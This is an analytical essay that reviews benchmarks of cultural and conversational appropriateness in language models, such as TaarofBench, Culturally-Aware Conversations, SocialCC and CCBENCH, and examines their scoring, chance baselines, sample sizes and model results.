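The more informative part of the test pairs a description of someone following a custom with one of someone breaking it. Six of the seven models accepted the first kind far more reliably than they rejected the second. Some accepted both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. These models would have scored highly on a quiz that covered only correct behaviour.

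Training on more Persian text did not fix this. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73% of the violations and accepted 63% of the proper behaviour. Dorna2, a version of that model trained further on Persian, rejected 30% of the violations and accepted 91% of the proper behaviour. The average of the two scores fell from 68% to about 60%, so the extra training mainly made the model accept more behaviour, whether proper or not. The original Dorna also did no better than Llama 3 on the English version of TaarofBench.

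### Counting the changes in an e-mail

A single score for a reply does not show which part of its style is wrong. Tenzer and colleagues used a coding scheme from linguistics to examine each part separately. They took five e-mails that American employees had written to an imaginary supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translated each e-mail into Japanese with three prompts. The first asked only for a translation, the second said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitable tone, and the third added rules of Japanese business etiquette.

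A native Japanese speaker and a specialist in cross-cultural communication then spent about 50 hours going through the e-mails by hand. They coded formality (such as names and titles), directness, and mitigation, meaning words that soften or strengthen what the writer is doing. The table shows how often some of these features appeared.

| Feature | English originals | Translation only | Reader described | Etiquette explained |
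|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrasing centred on the writer ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With the first prompt, GPT-4.5 dropped "I", as Japanese normally does, but still addressed the supervisor by first name. It used surnames once the prompt identified the reader, and job titles once the prompt included the rules. First names return in the last column because the writers now sign with their full names. The added intensifiers mostly strengthen apologies and thanks, so they make the e-mails humbler rather than more forceful.

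The e-mails' directness hardly changed, even though the third prompt explained that Japanese business communication is often indirect. The coders found only four to six relevant phrases in each set of five e-mails, too few to show a trend. Still, the result suggests that a model can get names and honorifics right without changing how bluntly it makes requests.

Fifty native Japanese speakers also rated the translations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, and their ratings suggest how much the changes the coders found mattered to readers. Translations from the plain prompt averaged 5.52, and those from the two longer prompts averaged 5.72 and 5.83. Both longer prompts did significantly better than the plain one, but the difference between them was not significant. Readers were fairly satisfied even with the translations that used first names, which the coders had identified as a clear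 departure from Japanese custom.

One change affected the content of the request as well as its manner. In the English e-mail, an employee asks for two more days because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation with the etiquette rules added the phrase "my failure to check properly". This kind of self-criticism makes a Japanese request more acceptable, but here the employee also admits to a mistake that the English e-mail does not mention.

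### What models choose when nobody lists the options

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave people and models the same task with and without answer options. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation, and the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both. In the multiple-choice version, the options combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Larger models chose much as people did. For a poor performance, they preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad" when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind.

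When people and models wrote their own replies, this device almost disappeared, with only 35 of the 1,248 replies (about 3%) using it. Both groups had many other options, such as a compliment followed by a suggestion. The multiple-choice version measured a real habit, but one that is only a small part of what speakers do.

In the open task, 156 evaluators preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of trials. But as performances got better, people shifted towards positive politeness, praising more and hedging less, while the models also praised good work but kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners could take hedged praise as a sign of disappointment, though they did not test this. They also could not explain the evaluators' preference, since preferred and rejected replies used nearly the same strategies. They suspect that evaluators picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

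However, models do not hedge consistently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models word their refusals and found that 90% were explicit. None of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals on average opened with an explanation. Models therefore seem to hedge praise that needs no softening but refuse bluntly. The studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it makes a single politeness score for a model look unhelpful.

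### One ritual, written rules and role-play

The free-production study did not compare cultures, and the e-mail study covers one model and one pair of languages. TaarofBench has an even narrower subject. Branco and colleagues object that it concentrates on one type of interaction in one culture, when an assessment of cultural alignment should cover much more. That is a good reason not to treat its score as a measure of general cultural skill, but the narrow focus also allowed Sadr and colleagues to say what a good reply should do.

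Their expectations come from written sources, which tend to describe a custom as if everyone followed it. Native speakers departed from the expected reply in 18% of the scenarios that call for taarof, and some of those departures may still be good manners in Persian. Politeness also varies within a language. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that age affected how directly German speakers made requests, and that British and Australian students worded e-mails to their teachers differently. A range of acceptable replies would reflect this variation better than a single expected reply.

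Written rules can also cover cases they shouldn't. In one scenario, the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss suggests sushi. The expected reply avoids direct requests and does not mention "personal preferences like dietary needs" at first. A model that raises the allergy immediately gets no credit, even though an allergy is not really a preference.

Each scenario also tests only one reply, although taarof usually takes several turns. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A few scenarios include earlier turns in the context, such as one where a host has already offered chocolate several times and now expects the guest to take a piece. But the benchmark can't show whether a model that correctly refuses at first would go on to accept at the right point.

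Finally, the model plays a passenger, a guest or an employee, whereas a chatbot normally serves the person it is talking to and is not offered coffee or a free ride. The nearest equivalents might be playing down a user's compliment, or assuring someone who apologises for asking again that it is no trouble, and Iranian users may not want even that from a machine. But a tourist who asks whether to accept a driver's offer of a free ride needs to be told plainly that the driver expects to be paid.

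## A test that asks models to choose among five ways of saying the same thing

Each TaarofBench scenario has one expected kind of reply, although Persian speakers do not always give it. Culturally-Aware Conversations (CAC) accepts a range of replies. Havaldar and colleagues presented it at a workshop in November 2025 as an alternative to trivia about customs. A model reads the opening line of a conversation and five possible replies that say roughly the same thing in different styles, then picks the one that best suits a given country.

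### Three requirements

Havaldar and colleagues start from three requirements for a test of cultural conversation. The first is conversational framing. The test should examine how a model interprets and responds to cultural context in natural dialogue, because users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions about customs. The second is stylistic sensitivity, which means testing whether a model adapts its style while keeping the content the same. The third is subjective correctness, which means accepting several plausible replies, because people within a country differ.

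Most cultural quizzes meet none of these requirements. BLEnD's short-answer format comes close to meeting the third because it accepts any answer that a respondent gave, but it doesn't score wording.

### Six situations, eight relationships

Four professors of cultural psychology, behavioural science and communication helped choose six situations in which the ideal reply varies between cultures. The researchers gave each situation one axis of style, so offers of food, for example, range from insistent to yielding. The table shows one conversation from the dataset for each axis.

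| Style axis | Example |
|---|---|
| Directness to indirectness | One neighbour tells another that a storm damaged their shared roof |
| Politeness to rudeness | A boss criticises an employee's slides |
| Insistence to yielding | A grandparent offers a child some apple pie |
| Gratitude to expectation | Someone asks a friend to pick up groceries |
| Pride to shame | A parent tells a child about a career setback |
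| Self-disclosure to secrecy | A husband talks to his wife about stress at work |

The researchers then combined each situation with eight relationships: husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, co-workers, friends, neighbours, and strangers. The benchmark has one conversation for each combination, 48 in total.

OpenAI's o3 wrote a scenario for each conversation, then an opening line and five replies spread along the axis. The researchers checked all 240 replies and edited about 30 of them to sound more natural. In the apple pie conversation, the child says that the pie smells good, and the grandparent has these five replies:

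| Number | The grandparent's reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | "You must take a slice of it right now!" |
| 2 | "Then you should have a slice of it right here!" |
| 3 | "Would you perhaps enjoy a slice, dear?" |
| 4 | "If you wish, you can try a slice." |
| 5 | "You may have a slice if you'd like." |

The steps between these replies are uneven, but the scoring treats them as equal. The first reply is an order and the third is a gentle question, while the fourth and fifth are so close that many readers would struggle to say which is more yielding.

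To find out which replies suit which cultures, the team recruited 24 raters, three each from China, India, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria and the US. Eight were volunteers at the researchers' university, including all three Americans, and the other 16 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. For each conversation, the raters chose the reply that would be most appropriate in the culture they grew up in. They took 42 minutes on average, or just under a minute per conversation.

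Some of their choices, such as the Dutch preference for directness and the Japanese preference for politeness, fit earlier research. Others depended on the relationship. The Indian raters favoured more gratitude at work than within the family, where speakers could simply expect a favour, and Havaldar and colleagues link this to a strong sense of duty in Indian families. The Americans chose more self-disclosure than any other group, and the gap was widest outside the family. The Nigerians favoured insistence in every kind of relationship when offering food or gifts.

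These opinions come from three people per country, so they are weak evidence about India or Nigeria. But they show why the benchmark varies the relationship between speakers. If the raters are right, a quiz could not properly mark "Indians express gratitude openly" as true or false, because the answer is different at work and at home.

### From three opinions to an answer key

Havaldar and colleagues turn the three ratings for a conversation into an accepted range. They take the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean. The range is then:

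μ ± 0.674σ

The number 0.674 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which half of all values lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean. If opinions in a country followed a bell curve, the range would cover the middle half of them.

Suppose that the raters from one country choose replies 2, 2 and 3 for the apple pie. The mean is 2.33, and the distances from it are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, so:

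σ = √((0.33² + 0.33² + 0.67²) / 2) ≈ 0.58

The range is 2.33 ± 0.39, or 1.94 to 2.72. Both ends are then rounded to whole replies, which makes 2 and 3 correct. (Dividing by three inside the root, as some versions of the formula do, gives a smaller σ but the same two replies.)

Now suppose the raters choose 1, 2 and 4. The mean is still 2.33, but σ rises to 1.53 and the range to 1.30–3.36, so replies 1, 2 and 3 count as correct. A model gets the point for reply 3, which no rater chose, but not for reply 4, which one rater chose. The table applies the same calculation to other possible ratings.

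| Ratings | Replies that count as correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 2, 2, 4 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 and 4 | 60% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3 and 4 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% |

When the three raters give 1, 3 and 5, two of them would fail the item that their own ratings produced. Havaldar and colleagues do not report how well people do on the test, so the score a well-informed native of each country would get is unknown and may be well below 100%.

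Rounding also widens the ranges. A range from 2.33 to 3.67 includes only reply 3, but after rounding it includes replies 2, 3 and 4. This makes the test easier than "the middle half of opinion" suggests, especially where raters disagree.

### What guessing would earn

If an item has five replies and only one is correct, random guessing scores 20% on average. A CAC item has only one correct reply when all three raters agree. When they disagree, at least two replies count as correct, and guessing scores an average of 40% or 60% on items like the worked examples.

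Havaldar and colleagues do not give a chance baseline for the whole test. Calculating one requires every rating for every conversation, which the paper summarises in charts of means and ranges. The scoring formula still allows a rough estimate. Three raters choosing among five replies can produce 125 combinations, of which only five are unanimous. If the raters had chosen at random, a model that guessed would score about 55%, the average over all 125. Raters who share a culture should agree more often than chance, so the real baseline is probably lower, though almost certainly well above 20%.

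A model that always chooses the middle reply could score better than one that guesses. Reply 3 counts as correct in 103 of the 125 possible combinations of ratings, or 82%. It fails only when all three raters choose from the same side of the scale, or when two choose the same extreme and the third chooses the middle. Real ratings are not random, so this strategy would not necessarily score 82%. But averaging tends to pull the accepted range towards the centre, so a model could benefit from this strategy without adapting its style to anyone.

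### Scores for eight countries

Havaldar and colleagues tested five models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three were the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and newer models have since replaced all five. The table shows how often their choices fell within each country's accepted range.

| Country | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
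|---|---|---|---|
| US | 64.2% | 56.3% | 70.8% |
| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3% | 72.9% |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| China | 55.8% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| South Korea | 52.1% | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8% | 54.2% |

The five models' scores average 55.83% for China and 52.08% for South Korea, as given here, but the paper reports 55.43% and 52.88%. Each published figure appears to have one wrong digit. With the correct figures, China ties with Mexico and South Korea ties with Japan, but this changes nothing important.

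The size of the baseline matters much more. If guessers averaged 50%, the models' average for India would be slightly below chance and their average for the US 14 points above it. If guessers averaged 40%, even India's average would be above chance. Testing the five models on eight countries gave 40 scores. With a 40% baseline, 23 of these would be above the range that contains 95% of guessers. With a 50% baseline, only five would be (two for the US, two for the Netherlands and one for Mexico), and with a 60% baseline, none would be.

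Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the models "struggle with cultural adaptation". The scores are far from perfect, but without a baseline they do not show how much of the models' success came from recognising suitable styles and how much from generous marking.

### How much 48 conversations can show

Each score also comes from only 48 conversations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, a measure of how much a score would vary between different samples of questions. For a model that gets 27 of the 48 right, or 56.25%:

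√(0.5625 × 0.4375 / 48) ≈ 0.072

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 14 percentage points, in each direction. The model's score on a much larger set of similar conversations could plausibly lie between 42% and 70%.

Bowyer and colleagues warn that intervals from this formula tend to be too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 42% to 69%. The correction makes little difference for scores near 50% and matters more for scores close to 0% or 100%.

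A more serious problem for CAC is that eight conversations share each situation, so a model with the wrong idea about offers of food may lose several points at once. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow. The formula also assumes that the answer key is right, but three other raters might have produced a different key. If opinions in a country have a standard deviation of one reply, the mean of three ratings has a standard error of 0.58, more than half the distance between neighbouring replies.

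These uncertainties make it hard to rank the models, whose overall scores across the eight countries differ by at most six percentage points. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made 225 acceptable choices out of 384, GPT-4.1 made 222, Gemini 2.5 Flash 210 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 202.

The difference between countries is more consistent. The models averaged 64% for the US and the Netherlands and 54% for the other six countries. All five models scored higher on the US than any of them did on India. Havaldar and colleagues take this as a sign that models handle Western norms best, which is plausible because much of their training text is Western.

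The 15-point gap between the two countries could also come from different baselines. If the American raters disagreed more than the Indian ones, the American ranges of accepted replies would be wider and guessing would score higher. One extra accepted reply in three-quarters of the conversations would be enough to produce the whole gap. This is somewhat less likely because three volunteers from one American university probably agree more than three strangers would.

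It is also possible that the models hardly adapted. A model that made the same 48 choices for every country would score well wherever its usual style fit. The paper reports whether each choice was acceptable, but not whether models changed their choices between countries. High scores for the US could therefore come from a default American style, much as Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models defaulted to American facts when a question named no country.

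### Does the style change while the content stays the same?

CAC meets its own requirement for stylistic sensitivity better than it meets its others. All five replies deal with the same event and, in principle, only their style makes them right or wrong, so a model can't get points for knowing about apple pie or storm damage.

Some replies also change the facts. The stressed husband's most open reply is that he is "really scared about our future", while his most secretive one, that "there's nothing serious going on", leaves his wife with a false belief. In the roof conversation, the neighbour knows about the damage, and the most direct reply reports it plainly, but the most indirect one begins "I'm not certain, but I've heard". An indirect speaker might mention the storm and let the listener ask about the roof, without pretending to doubt something they know. A rater who rejects the secretive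 or indirect reply may therefore be objecting to its dishonesty rather than its style.

Subjective correctness is a partial success because its accepted range allows for disagreement, which an answer key with one letter cannot do. But the range only suits disagreement in which opinions cluster around a centre. If half of a country's hosts urge their guests to eat and the other half think this rude, the range will favour a lukewarm style that neither half would use. Three raters are also too few to estimate the spread of opinion. If ratings follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the calculated value.

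Even a good range can't show whether a model treats people from the same country as individuals. Zhao and Hawkins had models choose among fixed comments on a performance, then compared their choices with those people had made in an earlier study. People's choices were spread over several comments, but in most cases a model chose the same one every time for a given situation, even when the researchers varied its persona. In CAC, such a model could get every point for Nigeria by being equally insistent with every Nigerian.

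### A conversation that ends in a number

The test's weakest part is its conversational framing. The model receives the country, the situation, the two characters, the opening line and the five replies. Its assigned role is an expert in intercultural communication, and its task is to pick the reply that best reflects the country's norms, answering with only a number from 1 to 5. The test uses a multiple-choice question, although Havaldar and colleagues themselves point out that users do not usually put such questions to chatbots.

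*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides cultural intelligence into three capabilities. Cultural sensing is noticing that a request depends on culture, as a question about a typical breakfast does. Cultural scoping is working out which culture is relevant from cues such as a dish, a dialect word or earlier messages. Cultural fluency is giving a suitable reply, which requires accurate knowledge, attention to variety within the culture, and the right content and tone. In CAC, the prompt does the sensing and scoping for the model, and the test covers only the tone part of fluency.

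The test also asks the model only to recognise that tone among finished replies, not to produce it, and these can be different skills. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) used the same underlying items to compare models as "speakers", which must produce appropriate language, and as "listeners", which judge whether language is appropriate. It tested 14 models on two tasks and three on a third, and many did substantially better as listeners.

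The difference was largest for prompts that contained a false assumption. A question about the age of the current king of France, for example, assumes that France has a king. As speakers, the models had to reject the assumption in their replies, and as listeners they judged whether a reply had rejected it. On one set of prompts, the small open model Mistral 7B almost never rejected the assumption when speaking but was moderately accurate when judging. Across the tasks, a correct judgement did not reliably predict a correct reply to the same item.

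Some of this gap arises because the listeners had easier questions. In one task, only the listeners were told what the false assumption was. In another, listeners could guess between "true" and "false", while speakers had to come up with the right colour. The tasks also concerned presuppositions and logic, not politeness, so they do not show how much CAC overstates a model's ability to write in a suitable style. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a model that can choose a suitable style can also write in one.

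Giving every model the same goal can also hide how the models differ by default, and users seldom state a goal in their messages. Zhao and Hawkins found that when GPT-4o had no stated goal, its choices correlated at 0.99 with those it made when told to be informative, but at only 0.31 with those it made when told to be kind. With no stated goal, Llama 3.3 70B's choices were closest to those it made when told to be both.

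CAC requires models to answer with only a number, which may lower some models' scores, since Miao and colleagues found that models applied cultural conventions better after reasoning in writing. The scores could therefore understate what models can recognise. They could still overstate how well models would apply the conventions in their own writing.

### Whose conversation is it?

All the speakers in CAC are fictional people, and none of the eight relationships is between a user and a chatbot. A Nigerian rater who thinks a grandfather should insist on another slice of pie may not want a chatbot to insist on anything. People may also want a chatbot to be more or less direct than a boss, but CAC doesn't measure this.

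This objection matters less when a model writes on a user's behalf. A user who wants help with a message to an employee or a neighbour needs the style that the reader will expect, so CAC's relationships are the right ones for this task. However, the sender and the reader may come from different cultures, and CAC does not cover such cases because it specifies only one country per conversation.

Using English also limits the benchmark more for some purposes than for others. Havaldar and colleagues chose English because they could check and edit the replies themselves and many people around the world use chatbots in English. The benchmark therefore tests which English sentences suit people from eight countries. It leaves out ways of showing respect that English lacks, such as Japanese verb endings, and a Japanese rater has to guess how an English sentence would come across in a Japanese office.

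A model may also write differently in another language than it does in English when playing a native speaker of that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* compares advice that models wrote in English while playing such a speaker with advice they wrote in the other language, which was then translated into English. The role-played advice was generally more direct, and it was less formal and less attentive to other people's feelings.

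In one example, a user complains that their boyfriend responds to all feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's advice in Korean includes the hope that he won't hear the feedback as an attack. In English, playing a Korean speaker, the model suggests telling him that "we're not solving anything". When it has to choose a type of action, it chooses redirection in Korean and confrontation in English.

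The study did not check either kind of advice against real speakers, so it does not show which is closer to Korean norms. GPT-4o scored the style, which translation may have altered. The gap in attention to feelings was smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages. Still, CAC's English scores for South Korea or Mexico can't be used as scores for Korean or Spanish. They are more relevant to Koreans and Mexicans who write to a chatbot in English.

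### What survives

These objections don't undermine CAC's method of separating style from facts. To find out whether a model understands that Dutch and Japanese colleagues may expect different degrees of directness, a developer will learn more by asking it to choose among five versions of one message than by asking it about Dutch festivals. Some of the replies change the facts and need rewriting, but this would take hours and wouldn't require a new method.

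The combination of situations and relationships is also still useful, because it can reveal whether a model has learned only a national stereotype, such as "Indians are grateful", or also knows when people depart from it. The published accuracies do not show this because they combine all 48 conversations, but the same design could show it with more raters. Because the replies are ordered, the same data could also show whether a model that misses the range is too blunt or too timid, which is more useful to a developer than knowing only that it was wrong.

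The scores suggest only that the five models had an imperfect grasp of which styles suit which countries. The highest of the 40 scores was 35 out of 48, even though an accepted reply was always among the options. The prompt named the country, stated that culture mattered and supplied the wording, so the mistakes can't be due to a missed cue or clumsy writing. Some may be due to the opinions of three particular raters, and giving the same test to a few native speakers would show how many.

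## What happens when cues must be inferred over a conversation

In Culturally-Aware Conversations, the model gets one opening line and the name of a country. In a longer exchange, a user's background emerges gradually. Someone might open one conversation with "Namaste" and mention a week later that an uncle will make the final decision about an operation. The model's replies also affect what the user says next. A user who dislikes asking questions may stop asking them after a brusque answer, which leaves the model with fewer clues.

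People also keep some of their culture's norms and reject others. The user with the influential uncle may be happy to discuss contraception in plain words. Such individual differences rarely matter for the temperature units in CAPRI, because few people in France want anything other than Celsius, but they matter a great deal for conversational style. A model that identifies the country correctly still has to work out which of that country's norms this person wants.

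### Lilies for a Japanese friend

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) is an early interactive test with 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries. In each scenario, two characters played by language models discuss something that affects a third person, such as a present. One character, the "antagonist", has a description of a relevant norm and instructions to propose something that breaks it. The tested model plays the other character, and its prompt gives everyone's nationality but not the norm.

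The antagonist first makes the proposal, and the tested model earns a point for awareness if it notices the problem unprompted. The antagonist then hints that something may be wrong, and the model earns a point for knowledge if it can name the norm. Finally, the antagonist raises a question of values, such as whether to work on a national holiday, and a model judge scores the tested model's behaviour from 0 to 3.

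In one scenario, GPT-4o played a Japanese student choosing a present for a Japanese friend who had got into university. When the antagonist suggested lilies, GPT-4o called this a great idea and proposed adding a card. When the antagonist then asked whether lilies were a good choice for someone from Japan, GPT-4o replied that they can be associated with funerals and suggested cherry blossoms or a bonsai tree. Claude 3 Opus did much the same with apples in Nunchi-Bench.

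Overall, GPT-4o flagged 45% of the problems unprompted and named the norm in 61% of the scenarios, while GPT-4.1 flagged 69% and named the norm in 58%. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes avoid a mistake for a related reason. One model did not identify chrysanthemums as a sign of mourning in the Netherlands, but avoided them because of their link with death in China. This caution is useful, but every scenario contains a conflict, so the test cannot measure whether a model also raises doubts about harmless gifts.

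In SocialCC's published scores, the correlation between knowledge of customs and awareness across the 14 models is 0.72. It falls to 0.57 without the four models that knew least, and with only ten models left, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. This is still stronger evidence that knowledge predicts behaviour than the taboo results in CulShield, where one weak model produced nearly all of the correlation. However, both SocialCC scores come from the same conversations and the same judge, which may inflate their agreement.

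The behaviour scores are harder to use because the paper defines them in two ways. GPT-4.1 got 3, the top score, in 58% of the scenarios and 1 in 42%. The main text defines a 1 as pursuing the model's own goal and ignoring the other person's norms, but the judge's instructions define it as respecting those norms without fully reaching the goal. If the judge followed its instructions, the models behaved much better than the main text implies.

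SocialCC also makes little allowance for people who differ from their country's majority. Its value questions come from survey statements on which more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed, and its scenarios present the majority view as the norm to respect.

### A Nepali user who prefers plain speech

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around people who accept only part of their culture. It uses 60 personas, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The cultural norms come from health profiles compiled by experts in those cultures, and each norm rests on one or more values. For example, the Nepali norm of using hints or metaphors for sensitive health issues rests on harmony and modesty.

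Each persona randomly accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each value, and the average determines the persona's stance on the norm. A persona who accepts both harmony and modesty follows the norm of hinting, and one who rejects both avoids it. A persona who accepts only one averages zero and is neutral. "Avoid" therefore means the user does not want the model to assume this norm.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations between each persona and an assistant. Fifteen began with a message that a real person had sent to a chatbot, and three began with a health or lifestyle problem. The personas could use a cultural greeting or mention halal food, but could not say where they came from. They directly stated practices such as deferring to elders, but showed norms of communication only in how they wrote. For instance, one persona kept saying "yes" to show that they were listening, not to agree.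 Some conversations, such as one about grading, revealed no health norms.

The tested model reads this history and answers one of 52 questions from online health forums. For each norm that the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 has written a recommendation for the reply, and it then checks which recommendations the reply meets. This produces a follow rate, F, and an avoid rate, A, which the main score combines as a harmonic mean:

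score = 2FA / (F + A)

With the history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%:

2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) ≈ 0.115

The score is 11.5%, although the ordinary average of the two rates is 29.1%. The score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower rate, so a model cannot do well by assuming every user has left their culture behind.

### Most of the avoidance was there already

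The table shows both rates for four of the five models. The fifth, a Qwen model, often failed to finish its answer when given extra context. "Told" means the prompt listed the persona's norms.

| Model | Follow, no history | Follow, history | Follow, told | Avoid, no history | Avoid, history | Avoid, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
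| DeepSeek R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 23.7% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 25.5% |

Varadarajan and colleagues call the avoid rate "stereotype resistance", but GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3% without any information about the user, and adding the history raised it by only 4.4 percentage points. A standard reply that addresses one individual and does not mention elders or herbal remedies already suits someone who has no interest in either. Varadarajan and colleagues themselves attribute the high avoid rates to a Western default.

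The follow rate is a better measure of adaptation because default replies seldom count toward it. GPT-5.2's follow rate rose by 3.0 points with the history and by 18.7 points when the prompt listed the norms, so the history provided about a sixth of the benefit of listing the norms. An instruction to look for cultural cues step by step raised the follow rate to 10.3%, providing a little over a third of that benefit. In CAPRI, a similar instruction nearly closed the gap for the largest models, but those models had to infer only a country and a unit.

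GPT-5.2 still missed more than three-quarters of the wanted norms after reading a list of them, so inference is only part of the problem. The list also cut DeepSeek R1's avoid rate from 46.0% to 27.7%. A list that includes unwanted norms may lead a model to bring them up, though the paper does not test this.

The top scores are probably low partly because of how replies are scored. The average Chinese persona follows about eight norms and avoids about eight more, and the checklist covers them all. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to over 90% of the norms, yet the Chinese norms include avoiding appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th and keeping the body intact after death. A reply to a question about a rash would be very odd if it dealt with both. Other norms are habits that a good doctor might try to change, such as playing down pain or stopping medication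 once symptoms fade. Without a score for human health advisers, it is unclear how far 22% is from a good result.

GPT-5.2, which scored highest when models were given the history, also wrote the histories, selected the questions, wrote the checklists and graded the replies. On a sample of 50 replies, its grades matched one human annotator's only 64% of the time and the other's only 62%.

A smaller problem is that the paper's scores for replies without a history are too low for all five models. The paper gives GPT-5.2 a score of 3.6%, but applying its formula to its two rates gives 6.5%. The history therefore less than doubled GPT-5.2's score, rather than tripling it as the published figures suggest.

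Varadarajan and colleagues also found that models adapted least to the personas who followed the most norms. This is almost inevitable given the two rates. At GPT-5.2's rates of 6.5% for norms a persona follows and 51.7% for norms they avoid, a persona who follows eight norms and avoids two would have about 16% of their preferences met, and one with the opposite mix about 43%. The pattern is therefore not a separate finding about how models treat users who keep to tradition, though it is still bad for them.

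### Manner ahead of practices

For Afghan and Nepali personas, the models adapted more readily to communication norms than to practices, even though the personas had stated their practices openly and shown their communication norms only through style. This result is evidence against the idea that models handle cultural content better than conversational style. If it held generally, a quiz about customs could understate how well models adapt their style.

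However, most of the advantage came from norms that the personas avoided. A Nepali persona who rejects hints and metaphors wants a plain answer, which models tend to give everyone. The result would be much stronger if the models had also become gentler with personas who wanted hints, but they rarely followed any kind of norm. There were also only five communication norms for the Afghan personas and four for the Nepali ones. For Māori personas, the models did better on practices, perhaps because Māori customs and terms stand out in a conversation.

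CCBench does address one objection to Culturally-Aware Conversations, which is that all its speakers are people talking to other people. Varadarajan and colleagues used a model to extract norms from the health profiles and prompted it to adapt the communication norms to conversations with an AI. They gave the example of someone who uses respectful titles for elders but might talk to a chatbot as a peer. This is sensible, but a model's prediction of what Afghan or Nepali users want from a chatbot can't replace asking them.

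### A dinner guest from Kelantan

In CCBench, the history is complete before the tested model writes anything, so the model's early replies cannot affect what it learns. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses live conversations, in which a language model plays a user who asks for practical help over several turns and responds to what the tested assistant says.

In one scenario, a young woman in Singapore has a client from Kelantan, a Malaysian state, coming to dinner, and owns only a wok and a rice cooker. She does not mention his religion. His home state and the Malay title "Encik" suggest that he is Malay and probably Muslim, so she should avoid pork and alcohol and perhaps allow for evening prayers. The assistant inferred most of this in its first reply, which recommended halal ingredients and advised her to ask about his diet. She then asked for a single menu,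 checked what she could substitute for fish, settled on an omelette and asked how to invite him to start eating. If the first reply had recommended pork, the rest of the conversation would have had to be different.

Before each conversation, a model divides the scenario into three to five stages so that the simulated user reveals information gradually. The user moves to the next stage when the assistant's reply meets the conditions for the current one. The table shows how the paper's overview divides the information.

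| Role | Conversation | User's identity | Goals of the stages | Taboos and success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested assistant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simulated user | Yes | Yes | Current stage | No |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | All stages | Yes |

According to a later passage in the paper, the simulated user also has access to the hidden criteria. If so, it could use its knowledge of the taboo to give hints that a real user would not.

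The users come from 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, such as Tamil Hindus in Singapore and Catholics in Vietnam. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on 14,610 conversations each, half in English and half in a language of the user's region. The judge scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5. It also recorded the share of "clean" conversations, in which the assistant broke none of the listed taboos or safety rules. These are some of the results:

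| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.80 | 4.60 | 4.45 | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.58 | 4.28 | 4.47 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.69 | 3.54 | 4.24 | 3.82 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.38 | 3.94 | 4.08 | 3.80 | 83.8% |
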